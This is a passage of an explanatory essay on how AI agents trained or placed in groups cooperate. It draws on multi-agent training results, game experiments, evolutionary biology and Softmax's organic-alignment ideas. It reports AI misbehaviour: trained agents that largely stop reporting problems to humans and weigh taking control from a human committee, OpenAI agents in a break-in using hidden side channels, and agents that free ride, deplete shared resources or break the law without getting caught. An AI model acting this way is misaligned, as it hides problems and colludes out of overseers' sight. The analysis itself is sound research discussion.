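| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
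| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |

Most of the gain came from the extra tokens. On the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, giving a single agent as many tokens as the organisation produced about four-fifths of the improvement. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the organisation scored less than a point higher than the eight isolated agents. It did best on tasks that agents could split up before combining their results, while isolated agents did better where one lucky attempt was enough.

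The organisation was much faster, though. Its calculated running time, which excludes server queues, was about a third of the single agent's with the same number of tokens, and a little over half of the isolated agents'. It took 48 minutes on average for an olympiad problem, compared with 132 for the single agent.

None of this shows that a team reward is a better way to train a model. To show that, Zarov and colleagues would have had to train a single-agent version with the same compute, which was beyond their budget. Two other models each did worse in the organisation than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, so Avalon-M1-Mini probably did learn something about working in a team. But those two models may also have struggled with unfamiliar tools.

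Some changes during training do look like teamwork. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share with at least one review of a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. On software projects, CEOs increasingly hired a lead engineer to write most of the program while the others tested and reviewed it.

It is harder to say whether any of the specialists were lazy, because nobody estimated what each one contributed. Doubling the number of specialists produced only about a third more lines of code, but many projects had a fixed target, such as rewriting an existing library, which limited how much code a team could usefully write. On open-ended tasks, doubling the specialists produced closer to 60% more code.

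#### Cooperation outside the organisation

Zarov and colleagues tested whether the teamwork carried over to games they had not trained the model on, using versions saved between steps 50 and 200. The results were mixed.

In a public goods game, each agent chooses how much of its money to put into a common pool that benefits everyone. The agents contributed about half of their money on average at step 50. This rose to a peak of 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at about half. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout.

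Cooperation in a stag hunt fell more steadily. Eight agents each chose between hunting a stag, which succeeded only if at least six joined in, and hunting a hare for a guaranteed payoff. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 out of three to 1.47. The agents' reasoning focused increasingly on the risk that others might not join in, but did not become more selfish. This resembles Bacharach's team members, who may choose the worse outcome because each doubts the others. The agents doubted each other somewhat more than was warranted, since those in the same group tended to choose alike. About half the rounds succeeded, compared with the roughly 24% that would have succeeded if the agents had chosen independently at the 56% rate.

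When the agents fished from a common stock, they stayed close to the sustainable quota at every stage. In a contest between two teams, the share of tokens they spent on harming the other side fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. They kept much of the savings for themselves, and a pool that would have helped all eight agents never got more than 1%.

In the starkest game, a crew of eight had too little air, and two had to leave and die for the rest to survive. Unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. But in 2 of the 30 runs at step 200, the crew drew lots, most of those drawn declined to go, nobody else volunteered and the air ran out.

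Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model's cooperation became more conditional. It held up where agents could enforce it or where it benefited them within the game, and weakened where it depended on trust. One possible reason is that an agent's reward in training was always the same as its teammates', so it never had to handle a payoff of its own. The game results cannot confirm or rule this out, because the earliest come from step 50 and there is no similar model trained on individual rewards to compare them with.

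#### Fewer reports to humans

Zarov and colleagues also built three scenarios in which agents could do something harmful or report a problem to people outside the group. The agents almost always refused to do harm, but in two of the scenarios they largely stopped reporting problems.

| Scenario | Harmful action | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | No agent did so, out of 2,400 | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
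| Other agents press for a cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0–3% from step 150 |
| An engineer must sign a doctored safety report | At least 99% refused at every stage | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at the low point, 53% at step 200 |

The agents mostly still noticed the problem. In the takeover scenario, about nine in ten still considered overriding the committee in their reasoning at step 200, but none did it. The cyberattack scenario is a partial exception, because the share of runs in which any agent considered telling the evaluation team was 97–100% until step 180 and then fell to 70% by step 200. A different model also played the agents that pressed for the attack for the last three versions, so those results are not quite comparable with the earlier ones.

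Zarov and colleagues call the pattern insularity and suggest that reporting faded because training never rewarded it. The safety-report scenario doesn't fit this explanation well, because reporting there recovered to 68% at step 190 before falling again, though training had still not rewarded it. It is also unclear whether the team reward was responsible. Training may weaken any unrewarded habit, even in an agent working alone, and the missing single-agent version would have helped test this too.

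### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has published much less about how it trains agents together. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of a break-in by its own agents in July 2026, states that agents usually work in isolation during training and evaluation. For some samples, OpenAI turns on features that let a model delegate work to other agents, which can talk to one another. It also found rare cases in training where agents without these features used side channels to collaborate. OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training.

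According to Understanding AI's summary of interviews with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach objectives together. This was hard to get working because earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. About 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, but Brown credits the multi-agent approach with less than a tenth of the result.

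Outsiders have had to guess how OpenAI shares reward among agents. During the July incident, some agents gave up their own evaluation scores to get information for the others, which is surprising if training had rewarded each agent only for its own score. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a LessWrong essay, suggests that OpenAI had rewarded groups of agents for the sum of their scores. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving its own task, but could instead use the time to raise each of four teammates' chances by 5 percentage points. Helping would lower its own expected score by 0.1 but raise the group's expected total by 0.1, so a reward for the sum would encourage it. Agents trained this way might then keep helping each other in an evaluation where scores are not shared.

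A commenter on the essay suggests another explanation, that if OpenAI rewards subordinate agents for the result of the agent that directs them, they could have learned to follow whatever instructions they find around them. An agent trained on the group's total should give up its own score when it expects the group to benefit, while an agent that has learned to follow instructions should give it up when another agent tells it to. The commenter finds examples of both behaviors in the evaluator METR's investigation, so neither explanation seems sufficient by itself.

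The essay also notes that OpenAI had used team rewards before it trained language models this way. In its system for playing the video game Dota 2, a setting called "team spirit", which ranged from 0 to 1, determined how much weight each of the five players gave to its own reward versus the team average.

### How much to share

A setting like team spirit draws the self-boundary by degree. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, studied a version with three levels. Each agent belongs to a team within a larger system, and its reward is

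*ψ* × (own reward) + *φ* × (team average) + *ω* × (system average),

where the three weights add up to 1. They call the set of weights the agent's credo. All agents in an experiment had the same credo, and it stayed fixed.

The first experiment used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents in five teams of five. Cooperating lowered an agent's reward by 1, 2 or 3 and raised its partner's by 5. Agents that weighted only their own reward learned to defect, while those that weighted only the system average learned to cooperate with everyone. No credo, or way of weighting the rewards, can produce a higher total than full sharing in this game, because every act of cooperation raises the total.

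Sharing rewards within teams worked surprisingly well. Agents trained only on their team's average reward had an incentive to defect in eight of the nine versions of the game, yet they learned to cooperate in five. In at least one version, nearly all of them also cooperated with members of other teams, with whom they shared no reward. Radke and colleagues suspect that good experiences with teammates reinforced cooperation in general. If so, the agents cooperated more than their incentives justified, and longer training might have undone this cooperation.

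Full sharing did not do best in their other experiment, a simulated world called Cleanup. Six agents in three teams of two could pick apples for a reward or clean a river, which earned nothing but was needed for apples to grow. The table also shows how much an agent itself gains from picking one apple.

| Own / team / system weight | Gain from picking one apple | Average reward per agent | Usual division of work |
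|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.17 | 230.3 | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | 0.33 | 305.5 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 0.60 | 299.4 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 0.70 | 249.8 | fewer than 2 full-time cleaners |

Agents trained on two mixes earned 30% and 33% more than agents trained with full sharing. Full sharing rewards agents for exactly what the experimenters were measuring, so perfect learners would do at least as well with it as with any other reward. These agents did worse because they got stuck with four of them cleaning and two picking. Each cleaner already received a sixth of every apple the pickers collected, and its own first clumsy attempts at picking made little difference to its reward. This is close to the lazy agent problem, except that the agents were busy with the wrong job. When a fifth of the weight was on an agent's own reward,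 its own apples counted twice as much, and two more agents learned to pick.

The original dilemma returned when agents had too much weight on their own reward. With a weight of 0.4 on their own reward and 0.6 on the team's, some agents picked apples and left the cleaning to others. Agents trained only on their own reward did worst.

The 33% may not be very reliable. It is an average over eight runs, while the division of work comes from one typical run. In that run four agents picked about 600 apples each, which would average 400 per agent, compared with 305.5 over all eight runs, so some of the other runs probably went much worse. The agents were also small networks in a simple world. Zarov and colleagues trained their language model only with the fully shared reward, so their results don't show whether a mix would have done better.

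If credit assignment limits how well full sharing works, the best mix of rewards may change as agents learn. Radke and colleagues suggest adjusting the credo during training. For example, a designer could give more weight to each agent's own reward while the agent learns the basics of its job, then move towards full sharing.

### Agents that choose their own team

In all these experiments, the designer assigned the agents to teams. *Agents Incorporating Identity and Dynamic Teams in Social Dilemmas* (Tilbury and Hoey, 2022) describes a version of Cleanup in which agents choose whether to join a team, switch teams or work alone. The members of a team share all their rewards equally. Some agents are better at cleaning and others at picking, but no agent starts with information about which it is better at.

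Tilbury and Hoey expect teams to let agents specialise, since a good cleaner can clean all day and still be rewarded for the apples its teammates pick. They present this as preliminary work and report no results. One difficulty they foresee is that agents that are good at picking have even less reason to clean.

Letting agents choose their teams could make matters worse. Suppose one cleaner keeps the river clean enough for two pickers to collect 6 apples each. If all three share the apples as a team, they get 4 each. A picker that leaves the team keeps all 6 of its apples, while the cleaner and the other picker get 3 each. The other picker then has the same reason to leave. Once it does, the cleaner gets nothing and has no reason to keep cleaning, so the apples stop growing. Tilbury and Hoey plan to try rules that lock agents into a team for a while, which might prevent this.

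### An elastic self

Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2022), in *AI and the Sense of Self*, would let the boundary fade with distance. An agent has an identity set, which contains itself and anything else it identifies with, such as a teammate, a group or a cause. Each of these lies at some distance *d* from the agent, and its payoff counts with a weight of *γ*^*d*, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. The agent's own distance is zero, so its own payoff always has a weight of 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the agent's utility. With one other player at distance 1, this is

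(own payoff + *γ* × other's payoff) / (1 + *γ*).

They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 6 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating becomes the better choice once *γ* exceeds 1/3. At *γ* = 1/3, the agent puts three-quarters of the weight on itself and a quarter on the other player.

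That threshold assumes the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Against a player who is sure to defect, cooperating is better once *γ* passes 1/9. Against one who is sure to cooperate, *γ* has to reach 2/3, because defecting would then yield the 10. So at 1/3, two agents that were both cooperating would each still do better by defecting. Srinivasa and Deshmukh mention promising early work, but they only calculated these utilities and did not train any agents with them.

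The noise also returns when an agent identifies with more teammates. An agent with *γ* = 1/3 and three teammates at distance 1 gives half the weight to its own payoff. With 99 teammates, its own share falls to about 3%, and it again has trouble telling what its own actions achieved. A designer could increase the distance to the teammates, but the agent would then give each of them less weight.

Srinivasa and Deshmukh leave open how an agent should decide what belongs in its identity set. They also ask whether a few agents that identify with nobody could take over a population of agents that identify with one another.

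## Selection within and between groups

Evolutionary biologists have studied for decades whether a few selfish members, or defectors, can take over a cooperative population, which is much the same question Srinivasa and Deshmukh ask. The biologists found that the share of defectors can rise within every group yet fall in the population as a whole if groups with many cooperators grow fast enough.

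According to *Price's equation made clear*, biologists in the first half of the twentieth century commonly assumed that natural selection would favour whatever was good for the species, even if it harmed the individual. Around the middle of the century they realised that an individual's interests can conflict with its group's, so self-sacrifice needed an explanation. In the early 1970s George Price found an equation that separates the effect of selection within groups from the effect of selection between groups.

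### Two groups of ten

In a simple example, two groups have ten members each, with 8 cooperators in one group and 2 in the other. Each member has 2 + 5p offspring, where p is the share of cooperators in its group, except that cooperators have 1 fewer because helping uses up resources. Offspring behave as their parents did. The arithmetic is the same whether the members are animals or copies of a software agent.

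In the first group a cooperator has 5 offspring and a defector has 6. In the second a cooperator has 2 and a defector has 3.

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring of cooperators | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Offspring of defectors | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 76.9% | 14.3% | 55% |

Defectors do better than cooperators within each group, yet cooperators rise from 50% to 55% overall because most of them live in the first group, which produces 52 offspring to the second group's 28.

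For populations divided into groups, *The Price Equation Program* writes Price's equation as

Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* × Δ*p*).

Here *p* is a group's share of cooperators, Δ*p* is the change in that share, and *w* is the group's number of offspring divided by the average across groups. The left-hand side is the change in the overall share of cooperators. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when groups with a larger share of cooperators also have more offspring, and E is an average over the groups. The average group has 40 offspring, so *w* is 1.3 for the first group and 0.7 for the second.

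- Selection between groups: (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3) / 2 = +0.09
- Selection within groups: (1.3 × −0.031 + 0.7 × −0.057) / 2 = −0.04

Cooperators gain 9 percentage points because their groups grow faster and lose 4 because defectors outbreed them at home.

The equation is a form of bookkeeping that holds for any population, so it cannot predict what will happen several generations later, but it does show what to examine. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model of the evolution of altruism* applies it to a simulation in which altruists live in colonies. Selection within colonies tended to work against the altruists, so they could persist only if selection among colonies offset that loss.

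### If the groups never re-form

The gain of 5 points does not continue if the two groups simply go on growing side by side.

| Generation | First group | Second group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 14.3% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 5.9% | 62.1% |
| 5 | 60.1% | 1.9% | 58.5% |
| 7 | 48.7% | 0.5% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 0.1% | 29.1% |

By the third generation, the first group makes up 88% of the population. Because little of the population is left outside it, the gain from selection between groups shrinks, while defectors keep outbreeding cooperators within the group. After 18 generations, fewer than 1% of the population cooperates.

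Breaking up the groups and forming new ones helps cooperators only if the new groups also differ enough. At the start, the average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average defector in a group with 32%. This gap of 36 points gives the average cooperator 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 extra offspring, more than the 1 it loses by cooperating. If the 80 offspring then mix and form new groups of ten at random, the gap shrinks to about 9 points, which gives less than half an extra offspring, and the share of cooperators drops from 55% to about 52% in the next generation.

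So cooperators gain only while the gap exceeds one-fifth. William Hamilton had found a similar condition for families. A gene for helping spreads when the benefit, multiplied by the relatedness of helper and recipient, exceeds the cost. In the example, the gap takes the place of relatedness, whether cooperators end up together because they are family or for some other reason. *Price's equation made clear* credits the equation with clarifying how selection among relatives and selection among groups are connected.

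Groups sometimes have to differ greatly in composition for cooperation to persist. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* examines cooperators that die by helping their group. They could not persist when every group had the same mix of types. They persisted only when groups averaged about 1.5 individuals or fewer, so that most groups contained a single type.

The company chooses between these kinds of selection when it decides which agents to copy. Its weekly review copies the agent with the best individual record, which is selection within the group only. If the company ran many teams and copied whole teams in proportion to their results, keeping each team's mix of members, it would remove the loss of 4 points, and cooperators in the example would rise to 59%.

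In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported on selection between groups of hens that lived several to a cage. He kept or rejected whole cages instead of picking the best layers, and within a few generations the yearly death rate fell from 68% to 9%. The best individual layers are probably, in part, the hens that bully their neighbours. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* uses examples from animal husbandry, team sports and professional organisations to argue that selecting groups gives their members a shared fate. But once every team is a copy of the best one, the teams no longer differ and selection between them stops, even if a fifth of the members still defect.

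### How bodies restrain their cells

An animal is a group of cells that have nearly stopped competing with one another. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called the steps that produced such groups major transitions. At each step, individuals that had reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Single cells became animals and plants, for example, and some insects became colonies with sterile workers.

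Most animals begin as a single cell. If every group in the example likewise began with a single founder, each would consist entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. Cooperators would have 6 offspring each and defectors 2. A defector could exploit cooperators only if it arose by mutation within their group, and in the next generation its offspring would found separate groups made up of defectors.

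Many animals also set aside a germ line early in life, a small stock of cells whose descendants become eggs or sperm. A liver cell that divides when it shouldn't may have billions of descendants, but none will pass into the animal's children, so its lineage dies with the animal.

Animals also police their parts. Immune cells kill many abnormal cells, and honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. Damaged cells often kill themselves, and the gene TP53 helps trigger this when the damage is to DNA. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53 while humans have one, which may help explain why elephants don't get more cancer than people despite having many more cells that could go wrong.

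Cancer begins when a mutation lets a cell keep dividing when its neighbours would stop. Its descendants inherit the mutation, and any further mutation that speeds up growth or hides the cells from the immune system spreads among them. This is selection within a group, where the group is one body. Selection between bodies does little to prevent cancer late in life, when most cancers appear, because most animals have had their offspring by then.

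A tumour usually dies with its host, but a few cancers can spread from one animal to another. One began in a single dog several thousand years ago and still passes between dogs when they mate. Another spreads among Tasmanian devils when they bite one another. These cancer cells reproduce without the germ line, so their survival no longer depends on that of any one animal.

### Levin's boundary of the self

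Selection explains why bodies with cooperative cells are common. The biologist Michael Levin asks what makes a cell act as part of a body at a given moment. He defines a self by the scale, in space and time, of the goals it can pursue. A bacterium responds to nearby sugar over a few minutes. The cells in a salamander's stump can together rebuild a leg over several weeks and stop when it is complete, although probably no single cell represents a leg.

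In Levin's account, cells reach these larger goals by sharing signals. Channels between neighbouring cells carry electrical and chemical signals directly, so a problem in one cell affects its neighbours much as their own problems would. Cancer shrinks the boundary between self and world in the sense that a cell that loses these connections falls back on the goals of a single cell, such as feeding and dividing, and treats the rest of the body as surroundings. Levin's laboratory tested the idea by giving frog embryos cancer-causing genes and then changing the voltage across their cells' membranes. Fewer tumours formed, although the genes were still active.

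This means the self-boundary can move without any change in the genes. An AI team's boundary might likewise move without retraining. If the company cut the database agent off from the shared fault list, the agent would have little to work on except its own code. Restoring the connection would let it see its teammates' problems, but it might still ignore them. Levin's measure also doesn't assess whether a goal is good, since a system can pursue a harmful goal across a whole continent.

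*Alignment first, intelligence later*, an essay on AI design, takes Levin's research as a model. It argues that developers should start with the cooperative behaviour they want and then grow intelligence to serve it, and it presents Softmax as a laboratory trying this.

### Organic alignment

Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded Softmax, the company behind the red and blue button comparisons. It started in San Francisco with ten people, according to Core Memory's *Exclusive: Emmett Shear is back with Softmax*. Shear previously co-founded the streaming site Twitch and briefly ran OpenAI.

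Softmax's *Align to flourish* (2025) describes organic alignment as a process in which interdependent individuals adopt the flourishing of their group as an overarching shared goal. Liver cells and muscle cells, for example, do different things, but both serve the health of the organism. The paper contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or follows a set of rules. Softmax objects that hierarchical alignment works only until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. Control would then be less reliable for more capable systems, even though they need it more.

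In a conversation with Patrick McKenzie, *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* (2025), Shear used the example of a cell to explain how a member stays aligned with a group. He argued that a cell has a model of itself and of the whole it belongs to, can tell how close it is to dropping out, and acts to remain a part. He compared this to an attractor, a state a system returns to after a disturbance. He also thinks that something is part of a whole to the extent that treating it as a part improves predictions of its behavior, and that there is nothing further to find out about whether it is a part. This criterion is close to the causal test of Jørgensen and colleagues, but their test does not require a member to represent the group.

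According to Shear, cells are aligned without knowing it, and dogs seem to experience belonging to a pack. People can also ask whether a group is right for them, and join or leave it on purpose. He thinks a safe AI needs this ability because it will belong to several groups whose aims conflict and change. He therefore expects a good outcome to involve a very large number of AIs, each attached to particular people and through them to wider circles. He thinks aligning an AI with humanity in general makes no sense, because people are not aligned with one another.

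#### Care and policing

Shear argues that most people avoid crime because they care about those around them and about what kind of person they are, and that most cells likewise do not "want" to become cancerous. Police forces and immune systems catch the exceptions.

Cancer rates in transplant patients provide a rough test. These patients take drugs that suppress the immune system, and they develop cancer about two to three times as often as other people. That is a serious increase, but most of them still do not get cancer in any given year, which fits Shear's view. The test is imperfect because the drugs leave some immune defences working and do not switch off cell suicide. Shear cites cell suicide as evidence that cells try not to become cancerous, which would make it a form of care, but one could equally call it policing within each cell.

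On Twitter, Shear has compared failures of organic alignment to cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups. Each member of an organic group has to keep realigning itself, so small failures have many chances to occur. A hierarchy can fail all at once if a subordinate seizes control. He considers an AI already cancerous if it tries to grow into the single dominant system.

A critic asked Shear whether this depends on defence being easier than attack. He replied that the group needs members that generally try to stay aligned, and an immune system for when they fail. This doesn't fully answer the objection. A tumour often takes years to grow from one cell, which gives the body many chances to stop it, but a software agent with stolen credentials might copy itself within minutes. If one rogue agent can do enormous damage before the others respond, even a very low failure rate may be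 too high.

#### What Softmax has published

Softmax plans to train agents by reinforcement learning in simple game worlds until small groups learn to align. Those groups would then become the agents at the next scale, and the cycle would repeat until the agents could align with people. *Align to flourish* presents these steps as goals, along with the hope of a mathematical theory.

Softmax has also built a way to measure progress. *The Alignment League Benchmark* draws teams at random from a pool of agents and gives each team one score, to find agents whose teams do unusually well. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, the agents run a colony on an asteroid and can communicate only by moving and showing emoticons.

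In a group of ten with the payoffs above, replacing a defector with a cooperator raises the group's total by 4 offspring, although the cooperator has half an offspring fewer than the defector would have had. Ranking agents by team score therefore favours the cooperator, even in randomly drawn groups, while ranking them by individual record favours the defector. But a high-ranking agent may not care about its team, since it could also earn its rank by being very good at the game.

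Softmax published the benchmark's description without results. The software package for its games has since closed, and PyPI's *cogames* page directs users to a successor called Coworld. Softmax did not carry Cogs vs Clips over to Coworld. It now runs leagues of multiplayer games for people and their coding agents. It also sponsored work by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel on measuring how much each level of a system, such as the cell or the organism, contributes to explaining what the system does. Shear says the method still takes too much computing.

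The nearest thing to evidence about AI models in these texts is Agarwal's button comparison, which is inconclusive. More reasoning tended to make models less cooperative, which runs against Softmax's expectation that smarter agents will be better at aligning themselves. As a remedy, Agarwal proposes training models among other agents. It is still a thesis that such training would produce agents that see themselves as parts of a group and return to it when something pulls them away.

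### Where AI agents differ from cells

The cells of a body share nearly all their genes and normally die with it. The company's four agents might come from four developers, each with its own customers and aims. If the program fails, the company may close the project, but the model behind the database agent will go on running elsewhere. Nothing like a germ line ties the model's future to this team. The company could create a weak substitute for that tie by renewing its suppliers' contracts only when the whole team does well.

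Copying can make software agents more or less cooperative than cells. Restarting all four agents from one saved model every morning resembles an animal's return to a single cell, because it erases any habit of defection that an agent picked up the day before. But a developer can also retrain an agent for another purpose, and the agent may then return to the team with different aims.

Shear's plan rules out always restarting from the same model. He holds that an aligned AI must keep learning because families and countries change. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to keep a model learning without it eventually forgetting what it knew or getting stuck in one pattern. He therefore expects AIs to age, and proposes to start new ones from compact versions of those in their prime. Someone must then choose which AIs to start from, and choosing those with the best individual records would bring back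 selection within the group, which bodies evolved to suppress.

The comparison also leaves open who belongs to the whole. A group of AI agents could hold together very well and treat people as outsiders. Shear answers that people must treat AIs as members too, because an AI that people use as a slave will correctly conclude that it is not part of their group. This might help, but belonging to a flourishing whole does not guarantee survival. When a tadpole becomes a frog, the cells of its tail die, and the frog is better off without them. People who relied on organic alignment would need some reason to think that the whole would not be better off without them too.

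Agarwal is more cautious than Softmax is in its mission statement. He points out that cooperation among living things has also come with cancers, mass slavery and factory farming. He also warns that AI agents interacting with other agents might learn to defect and hide their motives faster than a single system would. He still thinks a world of many cooperating agents may be safer than one dominated by a single system.

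### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks expects selection to work against AI systems that cooperate with people. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems can easily meet all three, because companies customise them, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever sells.

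Hendrycks gives the example of one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some things that are illegal and profitable. If it does better, other companies may adopt it, and lawbreaking would then spread even though few people wanted it. Hendrycks expects agents that merely seem useful, or that are hard to switch off, to spread in the same way.

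Hendrycks thinks the ways altruism evolves in nature don't solve this problem. Returning favours makes sense for an AI only while people have something to offer it. Selection among relatives would lead an AI to favour other AIs, which have far more information in common with it than people do. Selection between groups would favour groups without people once people no longer add anything, and it would also make groups more hostile to one another. In Price's equation, *w* measures how a group does relative to other groups, so cooperators can spread by attacking other groups as well as by helping their own. If the first group in the example destroyed all the second group's offspring, the share of cooperators would be 76.9% instead of 55%.

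A weakness of the argument is its broad definition of selfishness. For Hendrycks, an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed has often behaved selfishly, even if it has no idea what a human is. It is not very surprising that systems which are selfish in this sense spread. The more important claim is that harmful traits will spread faster than useful and honest ones, which depends on what buyers can detect and what the law punishes. Hendrycks replies that buyers under competitive pressure choose what keeps them in business, so their choices are hardly different from natural selection. Hendrycks proposes remedies that include regulation and a coalition of AIs that restrains those seeking power.

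### When many agents share one set of weights

Hendrycks mostly treats AIs as separate individuals, but the company's four agents may all run on the same weights. If they do, selection among the four cannot change the weights, however differently the agents behave, because selection acts only on things that vary, get copied, and affect how often they get copied, and the weights do not vary within the team.

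The agents' instructions and saved notes can still vary. When the company replaces the documentation agent with a copy of the database agent, it copies the database agent's prompt and perhaps its notes about where to find spare computing time. Those texts are then the unit of selection, so a team can grow more selfish from week to week while its model stays the same. Selection on the weights happens elsewhere, when a developer decides which version of a model to release or customers switch models.

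Shared weights also change what counts as a sacrifice. Hendrycks describes a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder. The bee is altruistic as an individual but selfish at the level of its genes, because the queen and its siblings carry many of the same genes. An agent that gives up its computing time or lets the company shut it down likewise leaves its weights unharmed. In Zarov and colleagues' training, the agents shared both their weights and their reward, so no agent's weights could gain at a teammate's expense.

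By this measure, though, a rival company's agent that runs the same model is as close a relative as a teammate. Complete relatedness would favour helping the rival whenever its benefit exceeded the loss to the agent's own company. But relatedness alone doesn't give the agent a motive to help, and selection would favour such help only if it led people to use the model more. A company that caught its database agent working for a competitor would probably switch to another model.

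## Repetition, sanctions and binding agreements

The risk of losing a customer gives a developer some reason to build loyal agents. Other threats and promises can give members of a group a similar reason to stay loyal to it. Members may meet again, fine one another, sign agreements or refuse to deal with a defector. How much a group needs these measures depends on how its members behave without them.

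### When nothing enforces cooperation

If researchers tell a model in an experiment to earn as much as it can for itself and it defects, it has only followed instructions. Defection is better evidence of a model's own tendencies when the prompt sets no goal or sets a group goal.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models an individual objective, which was to maximise their own points in four one-round games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The five more recent models defected almost every time, while the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The average payoff was 7, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

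In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents no goal and had them play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% before its members split it equally. With all seven in one pool, each contributed token brought the group 1.6 tokens but returned 0.23 to the contributor.

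Four ordinary language models contributed between 69% and 94% of their tokens on average. Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed between 27% and 63%. The heaviest free riding came from o1-mini and o1-preview, while o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, so even this experiment doesn't show that reasoning in general makes models free ride. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, and all the reasoning models came from OpenAI.

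Newer models don't divide this way. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-round games, Gemini 3 Flash defected with reasoning both on and off. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and other games. Its sample prompt gives the rules, payoffs and past moves but no goal. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 57% of the time in this experiment. The two experiments used different instructions and different numbers of rounds, so comparing them can't show which difference made it more cooperative.

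These tendencies also change quickly between model generations. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations.

#### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, compared both kinds of objective. They asked three inexpensive models to write strategies for 20-round games. The instructions were either "Collective", with words such as "altruistic", or "Selfish". The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into a program. The programs played in groups of 4 to 256 and could see only how many members had cooperated in each round, not which ones.

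The instructions strongly affected cooperation. In a standard test of the public goods strategies, Claude Haiku 4.5's Collective programs cooperated 68% of the time and its Selfish ones 8%. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher payoffs. The table shows the result after 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled from the worst possible total to the best.

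| Game | Groups of 4: Collective share | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: Collective share | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, which helps cooperation spread in the way Price's equation describes. Some of the difference between small and large groups in the public goods game comes from the payoffs. A contribution of 1 brought the group a total of 2, whatever its size, so the contributor lost 0.50 in a group of 4 but 0.97 in a group of 64.

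#### Shortsighted or selfish?

The agents that overdrew their electricity reserve in *Draining the Energy Commons* each had an individual objective too. Each group had four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3), which could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round from the reserve, which refilled fastest when half full.

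The agents kept the reserve close to half full or above when it could replace as much as they needed. When it could replace at most 9.2 kilowatt-hours per round, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs at low reasoning effort. They could have avoided this by cutting flexible demand or storing more of their daytime surplus in the reserve.

Selfishness alone does not explain why the agents depleted the reserve. The researchers calculated that self-interested users would preserve it if they gave each round 95% of the weight of the one before, but would deplete it at 90%. The agents behaved like the less patient users. More reasoning effort helped Gemini considerably but did not clearly change the result for GPT or Grok. Even with a team objective, the agents might still have depleted the reserve if they had given the future as little weight.

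#### Cooperation that pays for nothing

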